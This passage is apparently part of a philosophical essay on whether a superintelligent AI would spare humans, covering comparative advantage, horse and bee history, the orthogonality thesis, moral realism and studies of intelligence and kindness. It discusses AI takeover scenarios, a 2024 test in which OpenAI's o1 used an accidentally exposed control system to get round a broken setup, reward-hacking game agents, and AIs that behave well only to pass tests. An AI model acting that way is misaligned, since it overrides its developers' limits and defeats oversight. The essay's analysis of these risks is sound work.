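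*Learning (more) from horse employment history* shows what is missing from this inference. In a day, a horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile). A tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. Ploughing an acre therefore means giving up 5 ton-miles of haulage with the horse and 10 with the tractor, so the horse has the comparative advantage in ploughing. A farmer has three acres to plough each day and can sell any haulage.

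| | Tractor alone | Tractor and horse |
|---|---|---|
| Horse ploughs | – | 1 acre |
| Tractor ploughs | 3 acres (0.6 of a day) | 2 acres (0.4 of a day) |
| Tractor hauls | 20 ton-miles | 30 ton-miles |

With the horse, the farmer can haul 10 more ton-miles a day. If haulage sells for 10 cents a ton-mile, the horse is worth $1 a day to him. He gains by keeping it if its food and stable cost 80 cents a day and loses if they cost $1.50, even though its comparative advantage is the same in both cases.

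Matthew Barnett made the same point about people in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. He used a standard model in which output is *AL*ᵃ*K*ᵇ, where *L* is labour, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, and *A* is the level of technology. In a competitive market, the wage equals the output one more worker would add, which is *aAL*ᵃ⁻¹*K*ᵇ. Since *a* is less than 1, the wage falls as *L* rises, and AIs that could do every job would in effect raise *L*. If *a* were 0.6, a thousand times as much labour would cut wages by about 94%, provided capital and technology stayed the same.

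AIs could also raise wages by building factories and inventing better technology, and Barnett thinks this could keep wages up for many years. But nobody can manufacture more land, and he expects invention to slow down eventually. He guesses there is about a one in three chance that human wages will fall below the cost of staying alive within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

Some views are more hopeful. *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that humans will own the AIs and spend some of the proceeds on things other humans make. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* quotes a prediction that governments would tax AI's owners or limit its energy use before they let people starve. *On comparative advantage and AGI* accepts that no economic law guarantees enough jobs, and considers ways to support people other than wages. These arrangements could work very well, but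 they assume that humans still own property and run governments. We can't use that assumption to show that a superior mind would treat humans well, because a mind that respected human property and laws would already be treating them fairly well.

A more powerful party can also take instead of trading. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example in which a person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person trades a video for two hamburgers, the AI saves 10 joules, because it uses 10 to make the hamburgers instead of 20 to make the video. If the AI took the person's 10,000 joules, it could make 500 videos.

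*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that Ricardo's result assumes either side can refuse the deal and look after itself, a choice horses never had. If England had conquered Portugal, England's ruler would still have wanted the Portuguese to make whatever they made most efficiently, but whether they had enough to eat would have depended on him.

Being able to bargain protects humans only while they have something that is easier to get by trade than by force. At first they would have a lot to offer. An AI that depends on people to run power stations and maintain chip factories has strong reasons to keep those people alive and cooperative. Butler's machines likewise depended on their mechanics, and his worry about what would happen once they no longer did is still reasonable.

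### Horses and bees

For centuries, new inventions made horses more useful. A horse could pull about fifty times as much on a canal as on land. Railways ruined competing coaches. Between Liverpool and Manchester, 29 coaches ran daily in early 1830 and one in 1833. But horses were still needed to carry goods and passengers to and from the stations. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, four times as many horses worked in English transport in 1901 as in 1851. Then engines took over nearly everything horses did. By 1960 the number of horses in the United States had fallen 85% from its peak.

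Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares discuss this history in *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that a similar fall in the human population would be the worst event in history. The horses that survived were either still useful or had owners who loved them. Yudkowsky and Soares think humans could not stay useful, because a superintelligence would find more efficient things to do with the matter and energy that humans use. Our survival would then depend on whether it cared about us.

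Horses lost most of their instrumental value when farmers got tractors, but many owners still did not treat them as worthless. Many farmers kept their old horses, partly out of affection. Of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from American farms in 1940, about 19,000, or 6%, went to federally inspected slaughterhouses. That share rose later but stayed below half, so much of the decline presumably came from breeding fewer foals. The number of horses has since risen, to about 6.6 million in the American Horse Council's 2023 estimate, mostly because people enjoy having them.

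Honeybees are a more encouraging example. People could do enormous damage to them, but instead breed and protect them because they pollinate crops such as almonds. That use would have been hard to predict 12,000 years ago. Humans might likewise turn out to be useful to a superior mind in some way that nobody has thought of, and it might keep them alive in case they did.

Usefulness of this kind gives only limited protection, though. Beekeepers look after honeybees, but most of the world's roughly 20,000 bee species get much less help. A mind that kept humans in reserve might decide that a few thousand were enough. Honeybees are valuable partly because nobody has built a cheaper pollinator, and a superior mind would be good at building cheaper replacements.

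Some optimists argue more generally that greater ability makes it easier to cooperate with or avoid a weaker party, as well as to kill it, so ability alone shouldn't make killing more likely. This reasoning is sound but incomplete, because greater ability also makes the resources the weaker party uses more valuable to the stronger one. As the AI in the hamburger example becomes more efficient, it can make more with the person's 10,000 joules, while the person's own work becomes no more productive.

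### Makers and breeders

Gorillas had no influence over what humans came to want. The people who build an AI choose what it learns from and which behaviour to reward, and they can test it and discard versions they don't like. An AI trained on human writing would also know far more about human concerns than we know about a gorilla's, though neither point would apply to aliens.

The usual reply is that developers don't write an AI's goals line by line. A language model consists of billions of numbers, which start out random. Training adjusts them repeatedly, first to make the model predict human text more accurately, and later to make it give the answers its developers score highest. Developers choose the text and the scoring, but training sets the numbers, and developers can't yet reliably tell from them what the finished system will pursue. Yudkowsky and Soares call AIs "grown rather than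 crafted" in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page on their site.

Developers don't specify every detail of an AI, but people can influence a thing without specifying it. Dogs are unusually fond of humans because, over thousands of years, people kept the animals that got on well with them. This is a hopeful precedent, but breeders had a great deal of time and could get rid of a dog that bit. The developers of a superior intelligence would probably have less time, and a system that recognised their tests might behave well just to pass them.

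Nor does understanding people amount to caring about them. A successful con man knows exactly what his victims want.

### Competition without appetite

Pinker pointed out that an AI need not have the appetites or the drive for rank that humans evolved. Humans have reduced wildlife mainly by killing animals for food and by taking their land. An AI would have no reason to kill humans for food, but it could still take their land, because a data centre needs land, water and electricity whether or not the system inside it wants anything in the way that animals do.

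In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky gives the example of the chess program Stockfish, which fights for every pawn without emotion because that is part of being good at winning. He also describes a 2024 test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a computer and retrieve hidden text. The computer had failed to start, so the model searched the network, found a control system that someone had left open by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the computer with an instruction to print the text.

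These two examples show that a system can pursue a goal persistently, and sometimes in ways its makers didn't intend, without hunger, ambition or a wish to dominate anyone. But they don't show that it would seek unlimited resources. Stockfish doesn't try to acquire more computers, and a system tasked with curing one disease might need many laboratories but would hardly need the whole Sun.

Yudkowsky replies that even if some AIs were easily satisfied, companies would keep building more ambitious ones because they are more profitable. A lazy AI might also build a hard-working one to serve it, since that could be the easiest way to get what it wanted. This makes it plausible that some AI would want a great deal, unless governments or other AIs prevented it. The animal analogy could hold even if only one sufficiently powerful mind were greedy.

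### The price of Earth's sunlight

Some people conclude that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Yudkowsky tests this idea with a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical shell of solar collectors capturing all the Sun's light. Sparing Earth would mean leaving a gap for the light that now reaches it, an amount that is easy to calculate.

At Earth's distance *d* from the Sun, sunlight has spread out over a sphere of area 4π*d*². Earth, with radius *R*, blocks a disc of area π*R*². The share it receives is therefore

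π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R*/*d*)² / 4.

With *R* at 6,371 km and *d* at 149.6 million km, this comes to about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 4.5 parts in ten billion.

The gap would have to follow Earth around its orbit. A permanent gap covering the whole orbit would take up about 4 parts in 100,000 of the sphere, some 94,000 times as much as a moving gap, but it would still leave more than 99.99% of the sphere intact.

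Yudkowsky compares the smaller share to a gift of $77 from Bernard Arnault, a French businessman whose fortune he puts at $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford to give that to a stranger, but he doesn't, because he has no particular reason to. He could buy a $77 biscuit "if he wanted to", and Yudkowsky's point is that whether he buys it depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. Yudkowsky is right on this narrow question. The solar system is so large that sparing Earth would take up very little of it, but that doesn't give anyone a motive to do so.

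Leaving humans what they need would take this small a share of a superior mind's resources only after it had built its collectors. At first, all of a new AI's machinery would be on Earth, where it would depend on the same power grids, mines and water as people do. Sparing humans might then take up a large part of its resources, though that is also when it would most need their help.

### How much care would be enough?

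Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, thinks an AI might well be motivated to help humans. He measures kindness by the share of its resources an agent would spend on helping weaker creatures get what they want, and he believes humans would collectively spend far more than a millionth. The United Nations Environment Programme estimates that $220 billion went to protecting and restoring nature in 2023, about 0.2% of the world's economic output. This supports his view, although some of that money was for people's own benefit.

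A very small share of the Sun's output would go a long way.

| Share of the Sun's output | Power in terawatts | Compared with the sunlight on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| One millionth | 380 million | About 2,200 times as much |
| One billionth | 380,000 | A little over twice as much |
| 4.5 ten-billionths | 174,000 | The same |
| One trillionth | 380 | About 1/450 |

A mind that gave humans a billionth of the Sun's energy could let Earth keep its sunlight. A trillionth would still be almost twenty times the energy that people now use, but Earth would freeze, so people would have to live in artificial habitats.

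Christiano argues that it is strange to be confident that kindness would make up less than a trillionth of an AI's preferences. In humans, the only minds of their kind we have observed, the share is at least a million times larger. Minds have many preferences, and one this weak would interfere so little with an AI's performance that training would put hardly any pressure on it to disappear. AIs also learn from human writing, and their developers reward them for being helpful. An objector might say that kindness is just a human peculiarity, like a taste for ice cream, that we shouldn't expect in other intelligent species. Christiano replies that any species that builds a powerful AI will wonder whether the AI will be kind to it, so the question is not peculiar to us.

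One example is still very little evidence, and it is better evidence about evolved animals than about AIs. But it makes extreme confidence in either direction hard to justify.

How the care works also matters. Christiano imagines an agent that sets aside part of its resources for weaker creatures. Another agent might add up everyone's interests and do whatever produced the largest total. If it gave human interests a millionth of the weight it gave those of its own kind, it would care about humans but might still take their sunlight. Each person's share of the light that reaches Earth is about 22 megawatts, enough to run more than 200,000 machine minds on 100 watts each, which is what a human body uses. Together, those minds' interests would outweigh the person's. If the first agent set aside a millionth of the Sun's output for humans, it could light Earth thousands of times over.

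Yudkowsky and Soares also object to the hopeful case because they think an AI would have to care about humans in just the right way, and that most ways of caring a little would turn out badly. An AI might grant every human wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity, or hold everyone to the moral ideas of the 2020s forever. It might count worms as people and build a paradise for them. It might keep humans but alter them to suit its taste, just as many people who love nature would get rid of the mosquitoes that kill children.

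Christiano answers that a person who wanted to help some creatures, and found that they hated the help, would try something else. Ordinary kindness works this way and doesn't require a complete theory of what the creatures want. Soares worries more about creatures that accept each step but end up with an outcome they would have refused at the start. During their exchange, Soares became somewhat more inclined to think that an AI might keep people alive and change them instead of killing them.

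The two sides are closer than they seem. Christiano doesn't expect AI to be safe, and put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. Even an AI with some kindness might kill people while fighting for control, and keeping them alive might take more resources than expected. But he rejects the claim that an AI would almost certainly care too little to spare anyone.

The comparison with animals may be too gloomy. A farmer who leaves his forest standing may lose much of his income, so his sympathy for the monkeys has to be strong to stop him from clearing it. An established superintelligence would have to give up very little to spare humans, so even weak sympathy would be enough, though it would still need some motive.

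### Other unequal pairs

Humans and animals are only one of many pairs in which one side has far more knowledge or power, and others have turned out very differently.

| Pair | What the weaker side can offer | What mostly decides its treatment | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents and infants | Almost nothing for years | Affection | Devoted care |
| Carers and people with severe cognitive disabilities | Little that employers would pay for | Affection, duty and law | Care, with some neglect and abuse |
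| Colonisers and colonised peoples | Goods, labour and knowledge | The value of their land and labour | Some trade, much dispossession |
| Owners and pets | Company | The owner's liking for them | Comfort without freedom |

A large gap in intelligence doesn't prevent devotion. Parents look after a newborn baby even though it can't bargain and is far less capable than they are. But evolution gave parents strong feelings for their children, and an AI would not get such feelings just by being clever. Humanity might be more like an ageing parent, since it would have made the AI and later come to depend on it. Adult children often look after parents who can no longer do anything for them, though less reliably than parents look after babies.

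The gap in ability between people with severe cognitive disabilities and those who care for them is usually permanent. Many families and professional carers spend years helping people who will never be able to return the help. Yet Nazi Germany murdered about 70,000 disabled and mentally ill people in gas chambers in 1940 and 1941, and its propaganda presented such people as a useless expense. The differences in ability were much the same in both cases, but those in charge disagreed about whether a person had to be useful to matter.

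Colonised peoples were no less intelligent than the colonisers. They could talk, bargain and keep promises, but this often didn't protect them. In the Treaty of Fort Laramie (1868), the United States recognised the Black Hills as part of a reservation for the Lakota and other Sioux. An army expedition found gold there in 1874, and Congress took the hills three years later. The Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that the government owed compensation, but the Sioux have refused the money because they want the land back. *Comparative advantage and AI* includes the objection that settlers bought large areas from Native Americans, and the reply that they took far more than they bought. Yudkowsky's explanation is that the land was often worth more to Europeans than the labour of the people living on it.

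Pets get food, shelter and affection without negotiating for them. But they have also changed to suit their owners. Breeders gave pugs flat faces because people find them appealing, and many pugs have trouble breathing as a result. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that humans would likewise change to suit a superior mind.

### Choosing the comparison

Someone who compares us to infants will expect a superior mind to be kind, while someone who compares us to the Lakota will expect it to take our land. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem, in which a new case belongs to many groups of similar cases and the prediction depends on which group is used. For example, a man who smokes and swims every day belongs to both a group with a short life expectancy and a group with a long one.

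Counting every pair of species is a poor way to predict how a superior mind would treat humans. Humans have no dealings with most species, so the count would make it seem that the strong mostly ignore the weak and do them no harm. But people and deep-sea worms rarely want the same things, while people and an AI would be using the same electricity. Choosing gorillas for the comparison because they are our relatives is no better, since being related to us isn't what put them in danger.

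An insurer estimating how long someone will live considers things that affect survival, such as smoking, and ignores the person's surname. We can choose between comparisons in the same way, by asking which features have changed the outcome in known cases. Intelligence does poorly on this test. American wolf populations, for example, recovered without any increase in the wolves' intelligence.

Other features better explain how the stronger side treats the weaker side. How wolves and disabled people fared depended on whether the stronger side cared about them. In the Black Hills, gold meant that the stronger side had more to lose by sparing the weaker side. Horses did well as long as nothing could replace them. A trading partner, unlike a conquered people, can refuse or call on someone who can enforce a promise. These features would change over time.

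| Feature | Animals among humans | Humans and a new superior AI | Humans and a long-established one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can they bargain? | No | Yes | Yes, with little to offer |
| Are they hard to replace? | Some are | Yes, while people run its power stations and factories | Probably not |
| What does sparing them cost? | Often a lot | Perhaps a lot | Very little |
| Does the stronger side care? | Somewhat, and unevenly | It depends on the training | It depends on what the AI has become |

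No single pair matches either of the last two columns. A new AI would be somewhat like the early European settlers, dealing with people who could help or obstruct it. An established AI would be more like a rich owner with an old horse he has no more work for. He can easily afford the hay, so whether he keeps the horse depends on how he feels about it, which we can't infer from the difference in intelligence between them.

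Aliens who could cross interstellar space would already belong in the last column when they arrived. They would presumably have little use for human labour, and Earth would be a small part of what they could reach. Humans would have had some influence over an AI's goals but none over the aliens' goals, so even a well-founded prediction about aliens would not automatically apply to an AI.

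## Whether greater intelligence brings greater moral concern

An established superintelligence could spare humans while giving up very little, so much depends on whether it would want to. Some people predict that it would be kind because it would understand why cruelty is wrong, and others that it would despise humans because it would see how little they amount to. Both predictions infer what a mind wants from how well it thinks, an inference that many people who write about AI reject by appealing to the orthogonality thesis.

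### What the orthogonality thesis claims

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the orthogonality thesis its name and standard wording. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) wrote that "intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Orthogonal axes are at right angles, like those of a graph, and a final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. The thesis is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal".

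By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An agent could use great skill of this kind to count the grains of sand on a beach. The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that strongly wanted to be stupid would probably soon make itself less intelligent.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong (2013) said that such exceptions make the thesis false if taken literally. He defended a restricted version: "High-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals", as long as the goals are not cripplingly complex and do not refer to the agent's own intelligence. He claimed only to have made the thesis more likely for the AIs that people could actually build.

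The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, so it allows intelligence and goals to be correlated among the minds that exist. Similarly, a person of any height can have eyes of any colour, but in a crowd of Dutch and Vietnamese people the taller ones would more often have blue eyes. Cooper (2022), in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, complains that people defend the modest claim that a superintelligent AI would not necessarily be benign, and then argue as if they had shown that intelligence and motivation have almost nothing to do with each other. Bostrom thought people could sometimes predict a superintelligence's goals, for example if competent designers set out to give it a particular goal, or if it began as a copy of a human brain.

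### Why many people accept it

One of Armstrong's arguments uses an imaginary machine, called an oracle, that accurately answers questions about what a given action would lead to. Suppose an ordinary agent wants to fill the world with paperclips. It could ask the oracle about each of its options and choose the one that leads to the most paperclips. Together, the agent and the oracle would be a superintelligence that wanted paperclips. Anyone who thinks such a superintelligence is impossible has to explain why nobody could build an oracle, or why it would stop working for agents with the wrong goals.

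Armstrong also considers the claim that all superintelligences would end up with similar goals, and quotes an online commenter who asked how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry. Designers who wanted an AI to have a different goal would try to stop that goal from changing. So would a self-improving AI, because it would be less likely to achieve its current goal if it stopped pursuing it. The claim is therefore true only if all these attempts fail.

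Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, explains why an AI might keep even a silly goal after thinking it over. Suppose a paperclip-making AI considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. Its only criterion for choosing between the two goals is how many paperclips each would produce, so it should nearly always keep its present goal. An exception would be if a more powerful AI promised it a huge number of paperclips for switching and threatened to destroy it otherwise.

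The way developers train AI systems also provides some practical evidence. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, points out that many systems are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns whatever behaviour earns the most reward. The same method can produce skill at very different tasks, depending on what the developers reward. Some game-playing systems have learned to go round in circles forever because that scored points. Dung leaves open whether such simple rewards could also produce the much broader abilities of a superintelligence.

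*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) takes the opposite view, dismissing the paperclip scenario as highly unrealistic because intelligence evolved to serve living things and what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This is a good reason to expect some combinations of intelligence and goals to be more common than others. But a spider's abilities serve the spider's needs and not the fly's, so a mind whose intelligence was shaped by its own needs might still have no concern for ours.

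### Contempt needs a motive too

People usually raise the orthogonality thesis in reply to those who expect a superintelligence to be kind, but it also applies to those who expect contempt. To despise humans, a mind has to hold them to some standard and care whether they meet it, and being good at planning doesn't supply such a standard. So anyone who accepts the thesis should be equally suspicious of claims that a superintelligence would be too clever to care about humans and claims that it would be too clever to hurt them.

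This doesn't make kindness, contempt and indifference equally likely. Kindness and contempt both require a mind to have some particular concern with humans, and indifference doesn't. That is a reason to worry more about indifference than about contempt, especially since an AI with almost any goal could use resources that people need. It is not a strong reason, though, because nobody picks an AI's goals at random, and the human writing that AIs learn from is full of concern with humans, both friendly and unfriendly.

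### Could a mind be clever enough to be dangerous but unable to question its goals?

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that people who fear superintelligence use "intelligence" in two senses. When these people predict that AI will escape human control, they mean general intelligence, which covers everything humans can do with their minds. When they claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, they mean only instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to a given end. Müller and Cannon accept each claim in its own sense, but think no single sense makes both true.

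Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent program whose goal is to win at Go. To be dangerous, it would have to think about more than the game and realise, for instance, that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, or that it can't win if someone switches it off. They see no good reason why a program that can think of bribery wouldn't also think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

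Häggström replies that it could have both thoughts and still not change its behaviour. The program could work out that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments, or would reduce the total amount of pleasure in the world. But this would change its behaviour only if it cared about the commandments or the pleasure, and it cares only about Go. If "bad" means bad by the program's own measure, then killing everyone is not bad unless it makes the program lose games, and a cleverer program would be better at seeing this. Dung similarly argues that a superintelligence might write better papers on ethics than any human philosopher and have no interest in following the advice in them.

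Müller and Cannon can fairly point out that humans reflect on their goals and change them. Häggström thinks this is partly because humans are confused about what they want, while Dung suggests that our most basic drives, such as those for food and air, never really change. These explanations probably do not cover every case. Someone who leaves banking to work with refugees may have come to want something new, rather than discovered what she wanted all along. The paperclip AI keeps its goal because the thought experiment gives it one fixed final goal, and Häggström admits that assuming advanced minds can have such goals is partly circular. A superior mind with many loosely held goals might revise them often, though it could as easily come to care less about humans as more.

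This objection does not refute the thesis if a mind can understand a moral consideration without caring about it. Moral philosophers have long disputed whether that is possible.

### The argument from moral truth

Someone who thinks that a superior intelligence would be good because it was intelligent can argue as follows:

1. There are moral truths, which do not depend on what anyone thinks of them.
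2. A mind that reasons better will find more of these truths.
3. Any mind that grasps a moral truth is moved to act on it.
4. The moral truths give weight to humans.
5. So a superior intelligence would be moved to give weight to humans.

*Against Coercion* (2026) defends part of this argument. It holds that if moral truths are as real as mathematical ones, an AI that was a genuine moral agent would adopt them whether or not its designers wanted it to. Häggström agrees that steps 1 to 3 together would defeat the orthogonality thesis, but he doubts that all three are true. He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

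#### Are there moral truths?

Moral realism is the view that there are objective moral facts. Dung reports that in a 2020 survey, about 65% of philosophers who work on the nature of ethics accepted this view or leaned towards it, while 26% rejected it or leaned towards rejecting it.

Sharon Street (2006) raised a difficulty for realists. Natural selection shaped human moral attitudes, such as the belief that we should look after our children, because they helped our ancestors reproduce. It would be a remarkable coincidence if these attitudes also matched truths that have nothing to do with reproduction. Realists can reply that evolution also gave us the ability to count, which we then used to discover a great deal of mathematics that never helped anybody survive. But someone who saw three lions go into a cave and two come out had a better chance of surviving if she counted correctly. Caring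 for one's children would have been just as useful to our ancestors whether or not there were any moral truths.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2012) offer realists a better answer. They argue that evolution can't easily explain the belief that a stranger's good matters as much as one's own, since acting on it would not have helped anyone pass on their genes. People seem to have reached that belief by reasoning, so it may be an insight that evolution did not distort.

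If there are no moral truths, this argument for a kind superintelligence fails. But then no superior mind could discover that humans are objectively worthless, because that would be a moral truth.

#### Would a better reasoner find them?

Singer's *The Expanding Circle* (1981) is the classic case for thinking that greater intelligence brings greater moral concern. He starts from the concern for relatives and partners that humans share with other social animals. Once people could talk, they had to justify their conduct to their group. "Because it benefits me" persuades nobody else, so they had to give reasons that others could accept. People who get used to reasoning this way eventually notice that their group is only one among many, and that a reason for respecting their neighbours is also a reason for respecting foreigners. Singer compares reason to an escalator, because people who step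 onto it may end up somewhere they never meant to go. He thinks reason should extend our concern beyond our own species to every creature that can suffer.

If Singer is right that reasoning tends to widen moral concern, a superior intelligence might extend its concern further than we have. However, his account begins with creatures who already care about somebody and have to answer to their equals. A mind that cared about nobody and had no equals to answer to could reason perfectly well without ever developing moral concern. It could care only about paperclips without contradicting itself, just as a person can like her own garden best while admitting that other people have gardens.

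Moral knowledge may also require something besides reasoning. A mind that had never felt pain might not understand why pain matters. It could still learn this from those who have felt it, just as a doctor who has never had a kidney stone knows that they are very painful. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung quotes, suggests that the capacities for responding to evidence and to ethical considerations may have a common basis. If so, it would be hard to build a very intelligent system that was insensitive to ethics. Dung replies that a system might be highly sensitive to ethical considerations in its reasoning without being motivated by them.

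#### Would it be moved by what it found?

David Hume thought beliefs alone never move anyone to act. A person who believes a child is drowning will jump in only if she also wants the child to live. On this view, a superior intelligence could know every moral truth and not act on any of them.

Thomas Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) tries to show that Hume was wrong. Nagel starts with a person's concern for her own future. If she knows she will need to speak Italian next month, she has a reason to start learning it now, even if she feels no present desire to. She only has to recognise that next month is as real as today. Similarly, Nagel argues, she can have a reason to relieve another person's pain because she recognises that he is as real as she is. Someone who thinks her own pain gives others a reason to help her, but sees no reason to help them when they are in pain, is treating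 herself as the only real person.

A selfish person could reply that she thinks everybody has reason to look after only themselves. She would then not be treating herself as special. And even if Nagel is right that she would be irrational to ignore other people's pain, she might still be intelligent in Bostrom's sense. Bostrom takes an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. His preference seems mad, but he could still be a brilliant planner.

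Russ Shafer-Landau's *Moral Realism: A Defence* (2003) takes a position between Hume's and the one the argument needs. He thinks a moral belief can motivate someone without a separate desire, but that it can also fail to, for instance when the person is exhausted or severely depressed. If moral belief can fail to motivate a person with an ordinary conscience, we can hardly be certain that it would motivate every possible mind.

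Some philosophers hold the stronger view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must have some motivation to avoid it. But for many of them, this follows from what they mean by a sincere moral judgement. They say that an amoralist, who can discuss ethics expertly but doesn't care about it, isn't really making moral judgements. As Dung points out, this is no comfort if a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone. These philosophers would say only that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong. Defining moral judgement this way makes step 3 true but undermines step 2, since we no longer have grounds to think that intelligence alone would lead a mind to make such judgements.

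In the 2020 survey, 41% of the specialists leaned towards the view that moral judgement brings motivation with it, and 45% leaned against it. If this view and moral realism were unrelated, about 27% would hold both (65% of 41%). Dung thinks realists are less likely than others to hold this view, so the true share is probably smaller.

#### Would the truths favour humans?

A mind could discover the moral truth, act on it and still do terrible things to us. Häggström recalls an example from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). If everyone ought to produce as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence that wanted to do right would have reason to replace us with something better at it, because human brains are a very inefficient way of turning matter into pleasure. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which it would leave us our own galaxy and use the others to produce pleasure. Müller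 and Cannon also think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't endorse that claim and note that extinction might not involve harming anyone.

These moral views may well be mistaken, and many others would forbid such a mind to harm us. But we can't tell from the first three steps which view is correct. A mind with strong moral standards could also look down on humans for failing to meet them. Moral insight would therefore make both kindness and contempt more likely than in a mind that cared only about paperclips.

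The argument needs all four premises. Someone who gives each a 70% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, should give the argument only a 24% chance of being sound. The argument is still worth taking seriously, and its conclusion could be true even if it fails, for example because developers had trained the AI to care about people.

### Reasons to spare humans without caring about them

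A superior mind might spare humans out of caution. Van Belle includes two such reasons among his proposed principles for a sentient superintelligence. One is that it is safer to protect beings that may be able to suffer than to risk harming them by mistake. He calls the other "recurprocity". A superintelligence may one day face a successor as far above it as it is above us, so it may spare humans in the hope that the successor will treat it the same way. He is highly confident in both, but his confidence in these and the rest of his list is subjective and lacks empirical support.

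The weight *w*, used earlier for human interests, makes the case for caution more precise. Suppose a superior mind thinks there is a 1% chance that humans matter as much as its own kind (*w* = 1) and a 99% chance that they don't matter at all (*w* = 0). The expected weight is then 0.01, so killing eight billion humans would be as bad, in expectation, as killing 80 million of its own kind. But this calculation matters only to a mind that wants to avoid doing wrong.

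Recurprocity doesn't require a conscience, because it relies on the mind's self-interest. It works only if sparing humans would make the mind's successor more likely to spare that mind. The successor would have to know what had happened to the humans and be disposed to reward kindness to third parties. If the older mind were building the successor itself, it would do better to build in some loyalty directly. People have long been able to apply the same reasoning to animals, and there is little sign that it has made them treat chickens better.

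Sparing humans might take so little of an established superintelligence's resources that even a slim chance of a reward could justify it. But one can also imagine a slim chance of a reward for not sparing them, since a successor might just as well be impressed by a mind that wasted nothing on humans.

Van Belle suggests that more sentient beings would be more moral, but he doesn't rely on this and has low confidence in it, partly because power tends to corrupt. He is more confident that superior minds would differ from one another more than humans do, so that the best of them would be better than any human and the worst more malicious. If he is right, how moral superior minds are on average may matter less than which of them has the most power.

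### Are cleverer people kinder?

Famous scientists are a popular but poor source of evidence, because anyone can find more examples on either side. Armstrong notes that they include humanitarians such as Darwin as well as Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's experiments on prisoners in the Second World War. Dung, summarising his own paper, repeats the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. Studies of large groups of ordinary people are more informative, and researchers have looked at prejudice, cooperation and the treatment of animals.

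Hodson and Busseri (2012), in *Bright Minds and Dark Attitudes*, analysed two British surveys that followed 15,874 people from childhood. Those who scored lower on intelligence tests as children tended to express more racist attitudes as adults, largely because they were more likely to hold socially conservative views. A meta-analysis by Emma Onraet and colleagues (2015) found an average correlation of −0.19 between cognitive ability and prejudice.

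A correlation of −0.19 is real but small. It means differences in cognitive ability account for less than 4% of the variation in prejudice. If both traits follow the usual bell curve, about 56% of people with above-average ability are less prejudiced than average, compared with about 44% of people with below-average ability.

Findings about prejudice also depend on which groups researchers ask about. *Studying a Heterogeneous Array of Target Groups Can Help Us Understand Prejudice* reviews evidence that many apparent causes of prejudice depend on the target. It reports that conservatives express more prejudice than liberals towards some groups and less towards others. The effect of intelligence may also depend on the target. *Cognitive ability, but not cognitive reflection, predicts expressing greater political animosity* reports that cleverer people were more hostile towards their political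 opponents. Some psychologists think that people need mental effort to keep their prejudices in check. If so, cleverer people may differ from others partly in being better at noticing which prejudices they are not supposed to express.

Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos (2019) gave people an intelligence test, divided them into higher- and lower-scoring groups without telling them, and had them play a repeated prisoner's dilemma within their group. In this game, each player does better in any single round by betraying the other, but both do better over time if they cooperate. The higher-scoring groups learned to cooperate much more. Agreeable people also cooperated more at first, but this effect soon faded. The lasting effect of intelligence therefore seems to come more from good strategy than from concern for the other player.

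A little algebra shows when cooperation is good strategy. Let each player get *R* in a round when both cooperate and *P* when both betray, and let a player who betrays a cooperator get *T*. After each round, the game continues with probability *d*. If one betrayal ends cooperation for good, a selfish player should cooperate as long as

*d* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*).

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, cooperating is at least as good as betraying if the game has at least a 50% chance of continuing after each round. Suppose one player is so powerful that it does as well after cooperation breaks down as it did before, so that its *P* is also 3. The required chance of continuing then rises to 100%, and betrayal is the better choice for that player if there is any chance of the game ending. The clever players in the experiment cooperated with people who could hurt them by refusing to cooperate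 in return. A superior intelligence might have no such reason to cooperate with humans.

The study most relevant to how a superior mind would treat lesser ones is about vegetarians. Catharine Gale and colleagues (2007) used data on 8,170 British people who had taken an intelligence test at age 10. At 30, 4.5% of them said they were vegetarian, although a third of these ate fish or chicken. Each additional 15 points of childhood IQ was associated with 1.38 times the odds of being vegetarian, or 1.20 times after adjusting for sex, social class and education.

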